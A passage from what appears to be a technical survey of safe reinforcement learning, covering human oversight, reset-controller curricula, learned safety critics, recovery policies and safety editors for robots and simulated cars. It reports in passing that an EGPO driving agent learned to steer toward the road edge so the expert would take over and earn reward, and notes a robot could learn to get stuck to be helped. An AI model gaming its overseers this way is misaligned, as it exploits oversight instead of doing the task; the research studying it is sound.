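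The figure of 166 was low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with this trained agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Training a classifier therefore takes the most human time when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is still there to block them.

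The examples also have to cover every kind of danger. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier's outer edge. The researchers estimated that they would have had to label for 70 hours to see it shoot at the other two barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a simulator. They suggest that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and watching that many would take a person at least a year.

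The classifier still saved a lot of work. In a short version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, compared with an estimated 125 hours to oversee all 5 million frames of training. (At the same speed, 5 million frames would take 500 hours, so the estimate probably counts only the one frame in four on which the agent chooses an action.)

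### An instructor with ready-made controllers

A programmed instructor needs no human labels during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare their method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch the child, and later with only knee and elbow guards. Their instructor has a set of reset controllers. When the task agent, or student, enters one of a controller's trigger states, that controller moves it to a safe state. The instructor does not need to know how to perform the task, but someone has to supply the controllers.

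A controller prevents every violation if its trigger states include all unsafe states and no action taken in any other state can lead directly into an unsafe state. The instructor also limits how often the student may rely on rescue. Suppose the designer accepts failure in 10% of episodes. If a student averages at most 0.1 rescues per episode with such a controller, it will fail in at most 10% of episodes without it, because every path to an unsafe state first passes through a trigger state.

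Any of these controllers would keep the student safe, but they affect learning differently. If a controller returns the student to the start after every mistake, the student may never reach the goal. Moving the student back one step lets it continue, but also lets it recover from mistakes that would end the episode in real use. The instructor therefore learns a *curriculum*, a sequence of controllers with rules for when to switch. It moves to the next controller once the student earns a high enough average reward and needs rescuing rarely enough. The instructor finds good thresholds and a good order by training one student after another and comparing their final performance.

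Turchetta and colleagues tested the method in two environments. Their Frozen Lake was a 10-by-10 grid with many holes, in which the student moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two soft resets returned it to its previous position when it came within one or two cells of a hole, and a hard reset returned it to the start. In Lunar Lander, the student had to land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that changed in every episode, with no sensor for its height above the ground. One controller confined it to a narrow funnel above the pad and the other to a wide one, and both stopped it whenever it crossed the edge.

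The table shows averages over several students, with training failures counted per student.

| Environment | Supervision during training | Success afterwards, unsupervised | Training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Frozen Lake | Soft reset, one cell from a hole | 85.0% | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Soft reset, two cells from a hole | 82.7% | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
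| Frozen Lake | Learned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | None | 88.5% | 1,251 |
| Lunar Lander | Narrow funnel | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| Lunar Lander | Wide funnel | 79.2% | 3.5 |
| Lunar Lander | Learned curriculum | 89.2% | 1.7 |

In Frozen Lake, the learned curriculum began with a soft reset to help students discover the goal, then switched to the hard reset, so that mistakes set them back again. An existing teaching rule that did not learn from earlier students reached only 57.4%. In Lunar Lander, the curriculum began with the narrow funnel, where students learned quickly but saw little of the environment, then moved to the wide one. The same curriculum worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network. They had two or three training failures each, compared with well over 1,000 without an instructor, and succeeded almost as often.

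The Frozen Lake instructor needed 30 earlier students to find its curriculum, and it scored each one by letting it act without supervision after training. The table's failure counts omit any failures in those tests. Safe training also did not guarantee safe behavior afterward. In one set of Lunar Lander runs, students from the learned curriculum failed in 10.5% of unsupervised episodes, compared with 7.9% for students trained without an instructor. The funnel controllers stop the simulated craft instantly, which a real spacecraft cannot do.

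*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned curriculum with a fixed schedule. It lets a simulated robot act freely within a safe region around its normal standing posture and widens that region during training. When the robot leaves the region, a ready-made recovery controller takes over. The task agent's update leaves out the controller's decisions but keeps the rewards that followed them, in effect treating the controller as part of the environment. Compared with the standard algorithm PPO, the method reduced training falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three simulated robots, with equal or better final reward. These results depend on already having a recovery controller, and on one of the robots, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall.

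### Reducing the human's work

Saunders and colleagues also proposed asking for human help only in dangerous or unfamiliar situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that this can work even when some mistakes are permanent. Their agent asks a mentor what to do whenever its current state is too different from those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. Over time, the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero, as does its average loss of reward compared with the mentor.

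The proof assumes that what is right in one state is a good guide to nearby states. The bound on the total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps give a bound of about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle but does not guarantee that it will be quick.

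Another way to save labour is to learn more from each label. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, ask a person only to stop a robot's run when it becomes unsafe. Their system records the state at that moment and later raises an alarm in any state close enough to a recorded one. It sets the distance using conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees that, on average, the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of unsafe runs. The alarm can trigger a backup mode. In 30 flights over six navigation tasks, this made a quadcopter's controller safer.

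The method can work with about 25 unsafe examples, but with $N$ examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without raising an alarm everywhere is $1/(N+1)$, or 3.8% for 25. Guaranteeing at most one miss in 1,000 would take 999 examples. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed policy, and a task agent that keeps learning may begin to fail in new ways.

Outside driving simulators, where people can take over the wheel, much of the recent work trains robot arms on real hardware. In HIL-SERL, a common method, an operator watches the arm and takes control to correct it. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most of this labour goes into attempts that are safe but make no progress. Their program estimates how close the arm is to completing its task. When that estimate stops rising for a while, the program steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier recovery.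 Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with only 20 test episodes per task, that difference could be due to chance.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument about progress. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot in 24 training runs. They tended to step in after progress had stalled, rather than in response to a single bad action, and their corrections were often poor. Researchers who use simulated overseers often assume that people respond to single bad actions and correct them well. The tasks involved no serious danger, so the study does not show how quickly people would react to danger.

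Because the corrections were imperfect, Teegavarapu and colleagues treated them as suggestions. The robot receives a small bonus for the human's corrective actions. A second value estimate leaves out this bonus, which keeps it from raising the value of the steps before the takeover. Otherwise the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be helped. On three real tasks with one operator, the method needed almost 30% less human effort than the alternatives.

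In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the operator with a programmed instructor called AutoSERL. When the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from a single recorded demonstration, the instructor guides it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the instructor moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The instructor switches off after the first successful episode with fewer than ten interventions, so that the arm can improve on the demonstration. In tests with fixed starting positions, AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

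In a later comparison in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), AutoSERL still needed human help. In one example, the gripper closed without picking up a ring, and AutoSERL carried out the rest of the movement with the gripper empty. *UniIntervene++* chooses among the task policy, a return to a demonstrated path and a programmed plan that can open the gripper and try again. Like DESTA, it penalizes each assisted action, and it regularly lets the task policy act alone to measure how much that policy has improved. On one task, the task policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

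Averaged over five tasks, a human controlled 0.77% of the training steps with *UniIntervene++*, 14.29% with AutoSERL, 18.84% with *UniIntervene* and 54.03% with HIL-SERL. These rates depend heavily on the operator and the set-up. On a task that both papers describe as wiping a whiteboard, a human controlled 30.5% of steps with HIL-SERL in the test by Deng and colleagues and 63.1% in the later test. The rates also exclude time spent watching, which the labour formula for Atari measures. *UniIntervene++* keeps a person available to take over in an emergency, so the operator may still have to watch every step while controlling fewer than one in 100.

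## Experiments with learned supervisors in robot control

A learned supervisor estimates the risk of each action from recorded failures, so it needs no operator at the controls and no hand-written model of the robot. This suits robots because falls and dropped objects are easy to recognise, but the movements that lead to them are hard to list in advance.

### A safety critic trained where failure is acceptable

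Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let a robot fail where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator, and then use the resulting safety critic to protect it in a new task. Their method, SQRL, needs only a signal $c(s)$ that is 1 if state $s$ is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

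where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the next action and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor. A violation ends the episode, so nothing after it counts. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, a certain fall has an estimate of 0.8 one step ahead, 0.64 two steps ahead and 0.33 five steps ahead.

The estimate also depends on how the robot chooses $a'$. If the training data come from an early policy that acts almost at random, falls often follow even a careful step near an edge, so the critic would rate that step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already filters the robot's actions. During pre-training, they also favour actions just below the risk threshold, because these give the most information about where the danger begins.

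In the new task, the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The training objective also penalises the task agent for proposing risky actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this keeps every policy in the new task within the chosen risk. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the critic is exact and that pre-training covered every state and action that comes up later. A robot that learns to run faster will probably violate the second assumption, because it enters states it never reached at lower speed.

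In simulation, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 with SQRL's safety critic, and about three times as often without it. In another task, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than in pre-training. It dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but an agent whose actions the critic did not filter became better at turning it, because the critic could make the hand too cautious. The counts of falls and drops exclude failures during pre-training.

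The threshold controlled how much risk the robot took. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the robot walked around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

### Recovery RL step by step

SQRL can only choose among actions that the task agent suggests, and sometimes all of them are dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk. The method has five steps.

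1. *Record violations.* Before task training, the researchers collect offline data in which the robot violates the safety requirement under controlled conditions. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The data need not show how to do the task.
2. *Pre-train the safety agent.* The critic learns the equation above from the offline data. The recovery policy learns to pick actions with low estimated risk, either directly or by planning with a learned model of the robot's motion.
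3. *Check each proposal.* The critic estimates the risk of the proposed action, assuming that the safety agent stays in place afterwards.
4. *Switch if necessary.* If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the robot executes the recovery policy's action instead.
5. *Update all three parts.* The task agent, the critic and the recovery policy keep learning from new experience throughout training.

Suppose the robot is passing an obstacle, the threshold is 0.3 and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8, the values for one of the navigation tasks. If the task agent proposes to keep its distance, with an estimated risk of 0.1, the robot does so. If it proposes to cut the corner, with an estimated risk of 0.5, the recovery policy takes over and steers the robot away. The recovery policy stays in control until the task agent proposes an action with an estimated risk of 0.3 or less. The threshold applies only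 to the task agent's proposals, so the robot executes the recovery policy's action even if its estimated risk is also above 0.3.

Because of the discount, an estimate of 0.5 could mean a 62.5% chance of a collision on the next step or an almost certain collision three steps away. The threshold therefore also determines how early the safety agent reacts. The agent overrides an action that makes a collision certain in five steps (an estimate of 0.33) but not one that makes it certain in six (0.26).

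### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues used six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. In three of them, a point-shaped robot had to get past obstacles or through a maze using its coordinates, and in a fourth it navigated a shorter maze using only images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and in one of these it also had to avoid a moving arm.

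The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five earlier safety methods, including a version of SQRL. Each of these trains a single policy both to earn reward and to avoid violations. Four of the five used the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison mainly tests whether a separate recovery policy uses that critic better than a single policy does.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to use images from an overhead camera to move the tip of an arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red plastic obstacles. The researchers compared Recovery RL with only two alternatives: a learner without safety constraints, and one that adjusts a penalty during training. They ran each method three times.

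They report that Recovery RL trades off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. These figures compare the ratio

$$\frac{1+\text{task successes so far}}{1+\text{violations so far}},$$

where adding 1 avoids division by zero. For example, a method with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and one with 99 successes and 49 violations scores 2, so the better method is five times as efficient. The figures therefore do not mean that the robot learned 20 times faster or had a twentieth of the violations.

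A method can also reach a high ratio by doing very little, since nine successes without a violation also score 10. In the separate counts, however, Recovery RL usually had about as many successes as the best alternative, or more, and was among the methods with the fewest violations, so inactivity does not explain its high ratios in general. The moving arm was an exception, where it succeeded less often than the best alternative. In both block-lifting tasks, the good results also depended on planning with a learned model, and a recovery policy without one did much worse.

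The ratio leaves out every violation in the offline data, which included 649 transitions with a violation for the surgical robot. The researchers also tuned each method to maximise the ratio on each task. Tuning on a real machine would itself cause violations, so Srinivasan and colleagues set their threshold during pre-training.

### Which parts matter, and which part fails

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in the block-lifting task without the moving arm. Performance fell sharply without offline pre-training, but much less when they froze the critic and recovery policy after pre-training. The robot rarely succeeded when the task agent's training data paired the result of each override with the executed action instead of the one the task agent had proposed.

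The method still worked well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, but got significantly worse with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common in the 1,000 transitions as in the full set, there were only about 18 of them.

They also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when violations occurred during training. The ranges in the table cover recovery policies with and without a learned model. The robot test used only the kind without one.

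| Task | Offline transitions | Of these, with a violation | Later violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In ordinary block lifting, the critic nearly always triggered an alarm before a violation, but either the alarm came too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the alarm could be used to call a human instead. On the surgical robot, the critic triggered no alarm before the violations, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

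An unreliable recovery policy can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to the learning algorithm PPO for simulated walking robots. They replaced Recovery RL's critic with a hand-defined safe region that widened during training, and its learned recovery policy with a ready-made controller, so their results do not apply directly to the original method. The adapted method reduced training falls from 17,458 to 1,753 on a four-legged robot called Go1, but increased them from 37,600 to 51,987 on another robot, Ant. In a replay of one training run per robot, the controller completed 70–91% of its recoveries on Ant and 97–100% on Go1.

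The controller is only part of the explanation, because the researchers' own method, SafeExplorer, had 866 falls on Ant with the same controller. SafeExplorer also learned to imitate successful recoveries, unlike the adapted version of Recovery RL.

### Missing data and moving targets

A neural network produces a risk estimate for any state and action, including those unlike anything in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an example with a simulated car and a *world model*, a network that predicts what the car's camera will show next. The training data contained no run in which the car entered a certain forbidden rectangle. When the researchers used the model to predict such a run, the prediction showed the car jumping out of the rectangle to a safe place. A critic trained on these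 predictions would rate the route as safe.

Overrides make it harder to correct overestimates and underestimates of risk equally. The safety agent blocks actions whose risk its critic overestimates, so it rarely gets data showing that they were safe. It allows actions whose risk the critic underestimates, so those errors are most likely to be corrected through the robot executing dangerous actions.

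The correct risk estimates also change during training. Suppose the recovery policy gets the robot out of a tight corner half the time at first, and 95% of the time later. Ignoring the discount, the true risk of failure after entering the corner falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but the critic's training data still includes old attempts, half of which failed. The task agent may also learn to move faster and make recovery harder, which would make old estimates too low.

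The task agent faces the same difficulty, because the effects of its proposals change as the safety agent changes, even within an episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue informally that the task agent can learn normally, but they assume that one of the two agents stays fixed, as do DESTA's theorems.

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a critic and a recovery policy on recorded demonstrations and then freeze both, so the safety agent stays fixed while the task agent learns. The critic uses a world model to predict violations a few steps ahead. The task agent also starts from demonstrations, so it explores less randomly than an untrained one. They tested the method on a physical Franka robot arm in three tasks: pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing while avoiding a moving obstacle, and a form of soccer in which the ball must stay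 within bounds. On average, the method reduced failures that required human intervention by 73.1% and improved task performance by 11.3%.

A frozen critic can't learn about new dangers, and Li and colleagues needed demonstrations of failure as well as recovery. Some failures are acceptable to stage, such as slowly touching a plastic obstacle under supervision, and others may come from a simulator or data from earlier tasks. These sources don't help much if the violation is too harmful to stage and the simulator doesn't reproduce what leads up to it.

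### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with missing data by training the critic to overestimate risk. They add the following term to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising this term lowers the risk estimates for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. If an action is equally common in both, the effects cancel. If the policy favours an action that the robot has rarely tried, the action's estimated risk goes up. The weight $\alpha$ controls the strength of the effect.

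The method filters actions much as SQRL does. It can use offline data but doesn't need them, and requires only a signal that marks each failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected risk of each new policy is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+B-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted risk, $\zeta$ is a sampling error that shrinks with more data, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much an action adds to the risk. $B$ is the possible overshoot from constrained policy optimisation, which grows with the largest change in future risk that the new policy can cause by choosing a single action. With $\gamma=0.99$ and updates of size $\delta=0.01$, a change of 0.001 gives a $B$ of about 1.4, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. An average overestimate of 0.014 would cancel $B$, so the guarantee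 is only meaningful if the critic is pessimistic enough to make up for the policy change.

In five simulated tasks, with four runs per method, the critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Stricter risk limits reduced failures further but slowed learning. Quite a few failures occurred even with a limit of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

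### Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous

A safety agent can measure how unfamiliar an action is, instead of raising the risk estimate. UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It counts any predicted step with too much disagreement as a failure. It then computes which actions could lead to a known failure or an unfamiliar situation, so it can intervene before the robot gets there.

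In a simulated test, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The arm's finished policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a safety agent. It failed in 30% with a safety agent that ignored disagreement, and in 20% with UNISafe. Two versions that were trained to be pessimistic but did not measure disagreement failed in 33% and 41%.

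These results suggest that measuring uncertainty works better than general pessimism, but they do not refute Bharadhwaj and colleagues, whose critic keeps learning from new experience. UNISafe also intervened on 38% of steps and ran out of time in 8% of trials, while the safety agent that ignored disagreement intervened on 7% of steps.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a physical robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the safety agent that ignored disagreement. The training data included 90 earlier failures. The researchers set the disagreement limit with conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar situations but not on missed dangers. None of these tests involved a task agent that was still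 learning.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, account for uncertainty when training a simulated four-legged robot. They combine several short-horizon critics into a cautious estimate of safety and change each action only as much as needed to improve its predicted safety. The robot had fewer catastrophic failures under pushes, noisy actions and changes of terrain, and its returns were competitive.

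*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to a physical robot during training. Its critic outputs a risk estimate and a measure of how little evidence supports it, and a recovery policy takes over if either is too high. The two simulated tasks were removing a block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg. In a third task, a physical Franka arm learned to plug in a USB connector without applying too much force or entering forbidden areas of a circuit board. The arm trained for three three-hour sessions with each method.

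The table shows the average number of unsafe events per training run and the final success rate on the physical task. All methods with overrides used the same recovery policy.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Block: unsafe events | Nut: unsafe events | USB: unsafe events | USB: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| High risk, SQRL-style critic | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
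| High risk, new critic | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| High risk or little evidence, new critic | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The new critic was no clear improvement when it used only the risk estimate. Most of the gain came from also overriding actions for which there was little evidence. Shithil and Liu stress that their critic is faster than a group of networks, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision compared with 8.2. The difference hardly matters for the USB task, where the robot chooses an action only every 100 milliseconds, but it could matter for faster robots or larger networks.

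Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu claim no guarantee of safety. In recorded USB runs, their critic detected 82% of the unsafe ones under normal conditions but only 57% in unfamiliar conditions, when the researchers added distracting objects or changed the cable's position. The method also still needs failure data. The researchers collected 200 runs from one region where USB insertion fails, and the critic's uncertainty there fell steadily as they trained it on more of them.

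## Experiments in racing and driving simulators

The safety agent of a fast car needs a replacement action that keeps the car under control. A slow robot arm can often stop when its safety agent raises an alarm, but a fast car that brakes hard may spin in a bend or be hit from behind on a motorway. The early test with a car driving around a block avoided this difficulty because the car was slow.

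### Editing the proposed action

Most of the learned supervisors described so far switch between two controllers. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, present SEditor, in which the safety agent adjusts the task agent's action instead. The task agent proposes $\hat a$, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 for steering, acceleration and braking. The safety agent, or editor, sees the proposal and outputs a change $\Delta a$ in the same range. The car executes

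$$a=\min\big(\max(\hat a+2\,\Delta a,\,-1),\,1\big).$$

If $\Delta a$ is zero, the proposal passes unchanged, and there is no alarm threshold to set. The factor of 2 lets the editor change full left (−1) to full right (+1), so it can override any proposal completely.

Two critics evaluate the executed action. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the future task reward, and $C(s,a)$ the expected discounted future cost. The two policies maximise

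$$\text{task agent: } \mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)\big],\qquad \text{editor: } \mathbb E\big[-\max\big(0,\,Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\big)-\lambda\,C(s,a)\big].$$

The task agent ignores the cost, but it learns from the value of the edited action and so adapts to the editor. The editor tries to avoid future cost while giving up as little task reward as possible. Training adjusts the weight $\lambda$ to meet a target violation rate, as in constrained learning.

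Suppose $\lambda$ is 50, and the task agent proposes an action with a task value of 100 and an expected future cost of 0.5. Leaving the action unchanged scores 0 − 25 = −25. Steering slightly to the right has a task value of 98 and a cost of 0.1, so it scores −2 − 5 = −7. Hard braking has a cost of only 0.02, but its task value is 80, so it scores −20 − 1 = −21. The editor steers slightly to the right because that option has the highest score.

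### Why closeness in value worked better

Earlier methods that correct actions usually keep the replacement close to the proposed action by penalising the squared distance between the two. Yu and colleagues argue that this distance is only a proxy for the loss of task reward, and a recorded episode of their racing task shows how the two can differ. At one point, the car has just returned to the track and faces an obstacle. The task agent steers left and the editor steers right. These actions are far apart, but the editor's is worth at least as much to the task. Later, the car is at the very edge of the track with an obstacle ahead. A small change in steering then decides whether the car touches the next section of track and earns its reward, so two similar actions have very different values.

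The experiments used two racing tasks with randomly generated tracks. In one, the car incurs a cost whenever it is off the track. In the other, it may leave the track freely but incurs a cost for hitting obstacles. Replacing closeness in value with closeness in action sharply reduced returns, and on the obstacle task the car hardly improved.

The choice made little difference on 12 navigation tasks from Safety Gym. The editor's changes were mostly close to zero on those tasks, but often as large as possible on the obstacle track. A version whose editor chose the whole action instead of adjusting the proposed one did clearly worse in Safety Gym but about as well in racing.

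### SEditor's scores

Yu and colleagues set a target of 0.0005 violations per step for all 14 tasks, or one violation in 2,000 steps. The Safety Gym benchmark normally allows 50 times as many. They ran each method with nine random seeds and combined safety and reward into one score:

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{target violation rate}}{\text{actual violation rate}}\Big)\times\frac{\text{task score}}{\text{task score of unconstrained SAC}}.$$

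A method that meets the target and performs as well as the unconstrained learner scores 1. The last column of the table is the average over the 12 Safety Gym tasks.

| Method | Racing: stay on track | Racing: avoid obstacles | Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEditor | 1.28 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| SAC with adjustable penalty, double-size policy | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| FOCOPS, which limits each policy update | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
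| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| SAC without constraints | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In racing, SEditor was the only method to meet the target by the end of training, so its score of 0.57 on the obstacle track means it earned a little over half the unconstrained return. The unconstrained car's score of 0.03 implies a violation about once every 60 steps. On the other track, SEditor earned more than the unconstrained car, which got lost because nothing discouraged it from leaving the road.

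Much of SEditor's lead in Safety Gym came from faster learning. With training extended to 10 million steps, its average was 1.04, compared with 0.89 for the single policy with an adjustable penalty. Recorded paths suggest that SEditor learned faster because the editor steered the task agent around obstacles, which let it keep exploring. The single policy learned to avoid obstacles early and then stayed in a small area.

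SEditor learns from scratch which actions are unsafe, so it meets its target violation rate only after many violations. The rate also occasionally rose above the target late in training. Yu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be catastrophic forgetting, which Saunders and colleagues observed in Pong.

### Learning the track's limits from a camera

In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) give their racing car only its speed and the view from a front camera, whereas SEditor's car gets a view of the track from above. Their method, SAGE, has a task agent that learns to drive fast and a safety policy that takes over when a safety critic rates the task agent's proposed action as too dangerous.

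The critic estimates how close the car will come to the edge of the track. Let $l(s)$ be the car's distance from the edge, counted as negative outside the track. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_S(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\,\min\big\{l(s),\,Q_S(s',a')\big\},$$

where $a'$ is the safety policy's next action. During training, $\gamma$ rises from 0.85 to 1. At 1, the value is the smallest distance the car will ever have from the edge if the safety policy takes over after the current action. Suppose the car is 5 metres from the edge now, will be 2 metres from it on the next step, and will then slide 1 metre off the track before it recovers. Its value is already −1. This is the idea behind the winning region and the control invariant set, but a neural network learns it from experience, so the guarantee no longer holds.

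SAGE's critic learns from near misses as well as failures, unlike SQRL's, but it needs to be given the distance to the edge during training. Chen and colleagues compared the learning rules on two textbook control problems with known answers, using the same randomly collected data. SAGE's rule separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly on both problems. SQRL's rule did reasonably well on only one, and the deliberately pessimistic rule of Bharadhwaj and colleagues did worse than SQRL's. The comparison gave SAGE an advantage, since the other two rules received only a failure signal.

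The main test took place on a simulation of Thruxton, a British racing circuit with a 3.8-kilometre lap. The simulator did not pause while the networks computed, so a slow safety agent would have reacted late. Leaving the track ended the run, so the share of the lap completed is a measure of safety. The researchers compared SAGE with the same task agent without a safety agent, and with a fixed safety controller calculated from a simple model of a car. The fixed controller also received the car's exact position. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five seeds.

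| Safety agent | Safety margin | Share of lap completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% ± 39 | 48 km/h |
| Fixed controller | 4.2 m | 49% ± 42 | 34 km/h |
| Fixed controller | 3 m | 26% ± 11 | 50 km/h |
| Learned safety policy (SAGE) | 3 m | 80% ± 23 | 53 km/h |

The fixed controller helped most early in training. With the larger margin, an untrained car completed almost 80% of the lap, compared with just over 5% without a safety agent, although it drove at less than 10 kilometres per hour. As the task agent learned to drive faster, the controller began to cause spins, because it responded to every alarm by braking as hard as possible and steering towards the centre of the track, which made a fast car lose its grip. The learned safety policy recovered more smoothly.

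The large standard deviations make the size of SAGE's advantage uncertain. Its published figures are also inconsistent. Its runs lasted 59 seconds on average, and at 53 kilometres per hour a car covers about 0.9 kilometres in that time, or 23% of the lap. For comparison, a conventional controller that plans with a model of the car completed every lap at 45 kilometres per hour.

On two Safety Gym tasks, SAGE had far fewer violations than constrained policy optimisation and PPO with or without an adjustable penalty, but its rewards were lower. SAGE has no cost budget, so it treats every violation as unacceptable even when the benchmark allows some.

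### An expert program that takes the wheel

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) use a trained driving policy as the safety agent. Because this policy can already drive, they avoid the problem of finding a good recovery action. They tested their method, EGPO, in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles.

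For each action the task agent proposes, the expert computes the probability $\mathcal E(a\mid s)$ that it would have chosen that action itself. If this probability is below a threshold $\eta$, the expert's own action replaces the proposal. Because the rule measures disagreement with the expert, it can also override an unusual action that is safe. It still worked better than a hand-written rule that triggered a takeover whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the roadside. The agent trained with the hand-written rule reached its destination in 57% of test episodes, compared with 85% for EGPO.

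EGPO also limits how often the task agent may cause a takeover. Without this limit, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because the expert then took over and earned the reward. Its success rate without the expert was zero.

The researchers trained each agent for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, and tested it on 50 unfamiliar road layouts without the expert. The table shows averages over five seeds.

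| Method | Test success | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| SAC with fixed penalty | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC with adjustable penalty | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 43% | 1.03 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 21% | 1.71 |
| Imitation of recorded expert driving | 57% | 0.13 |

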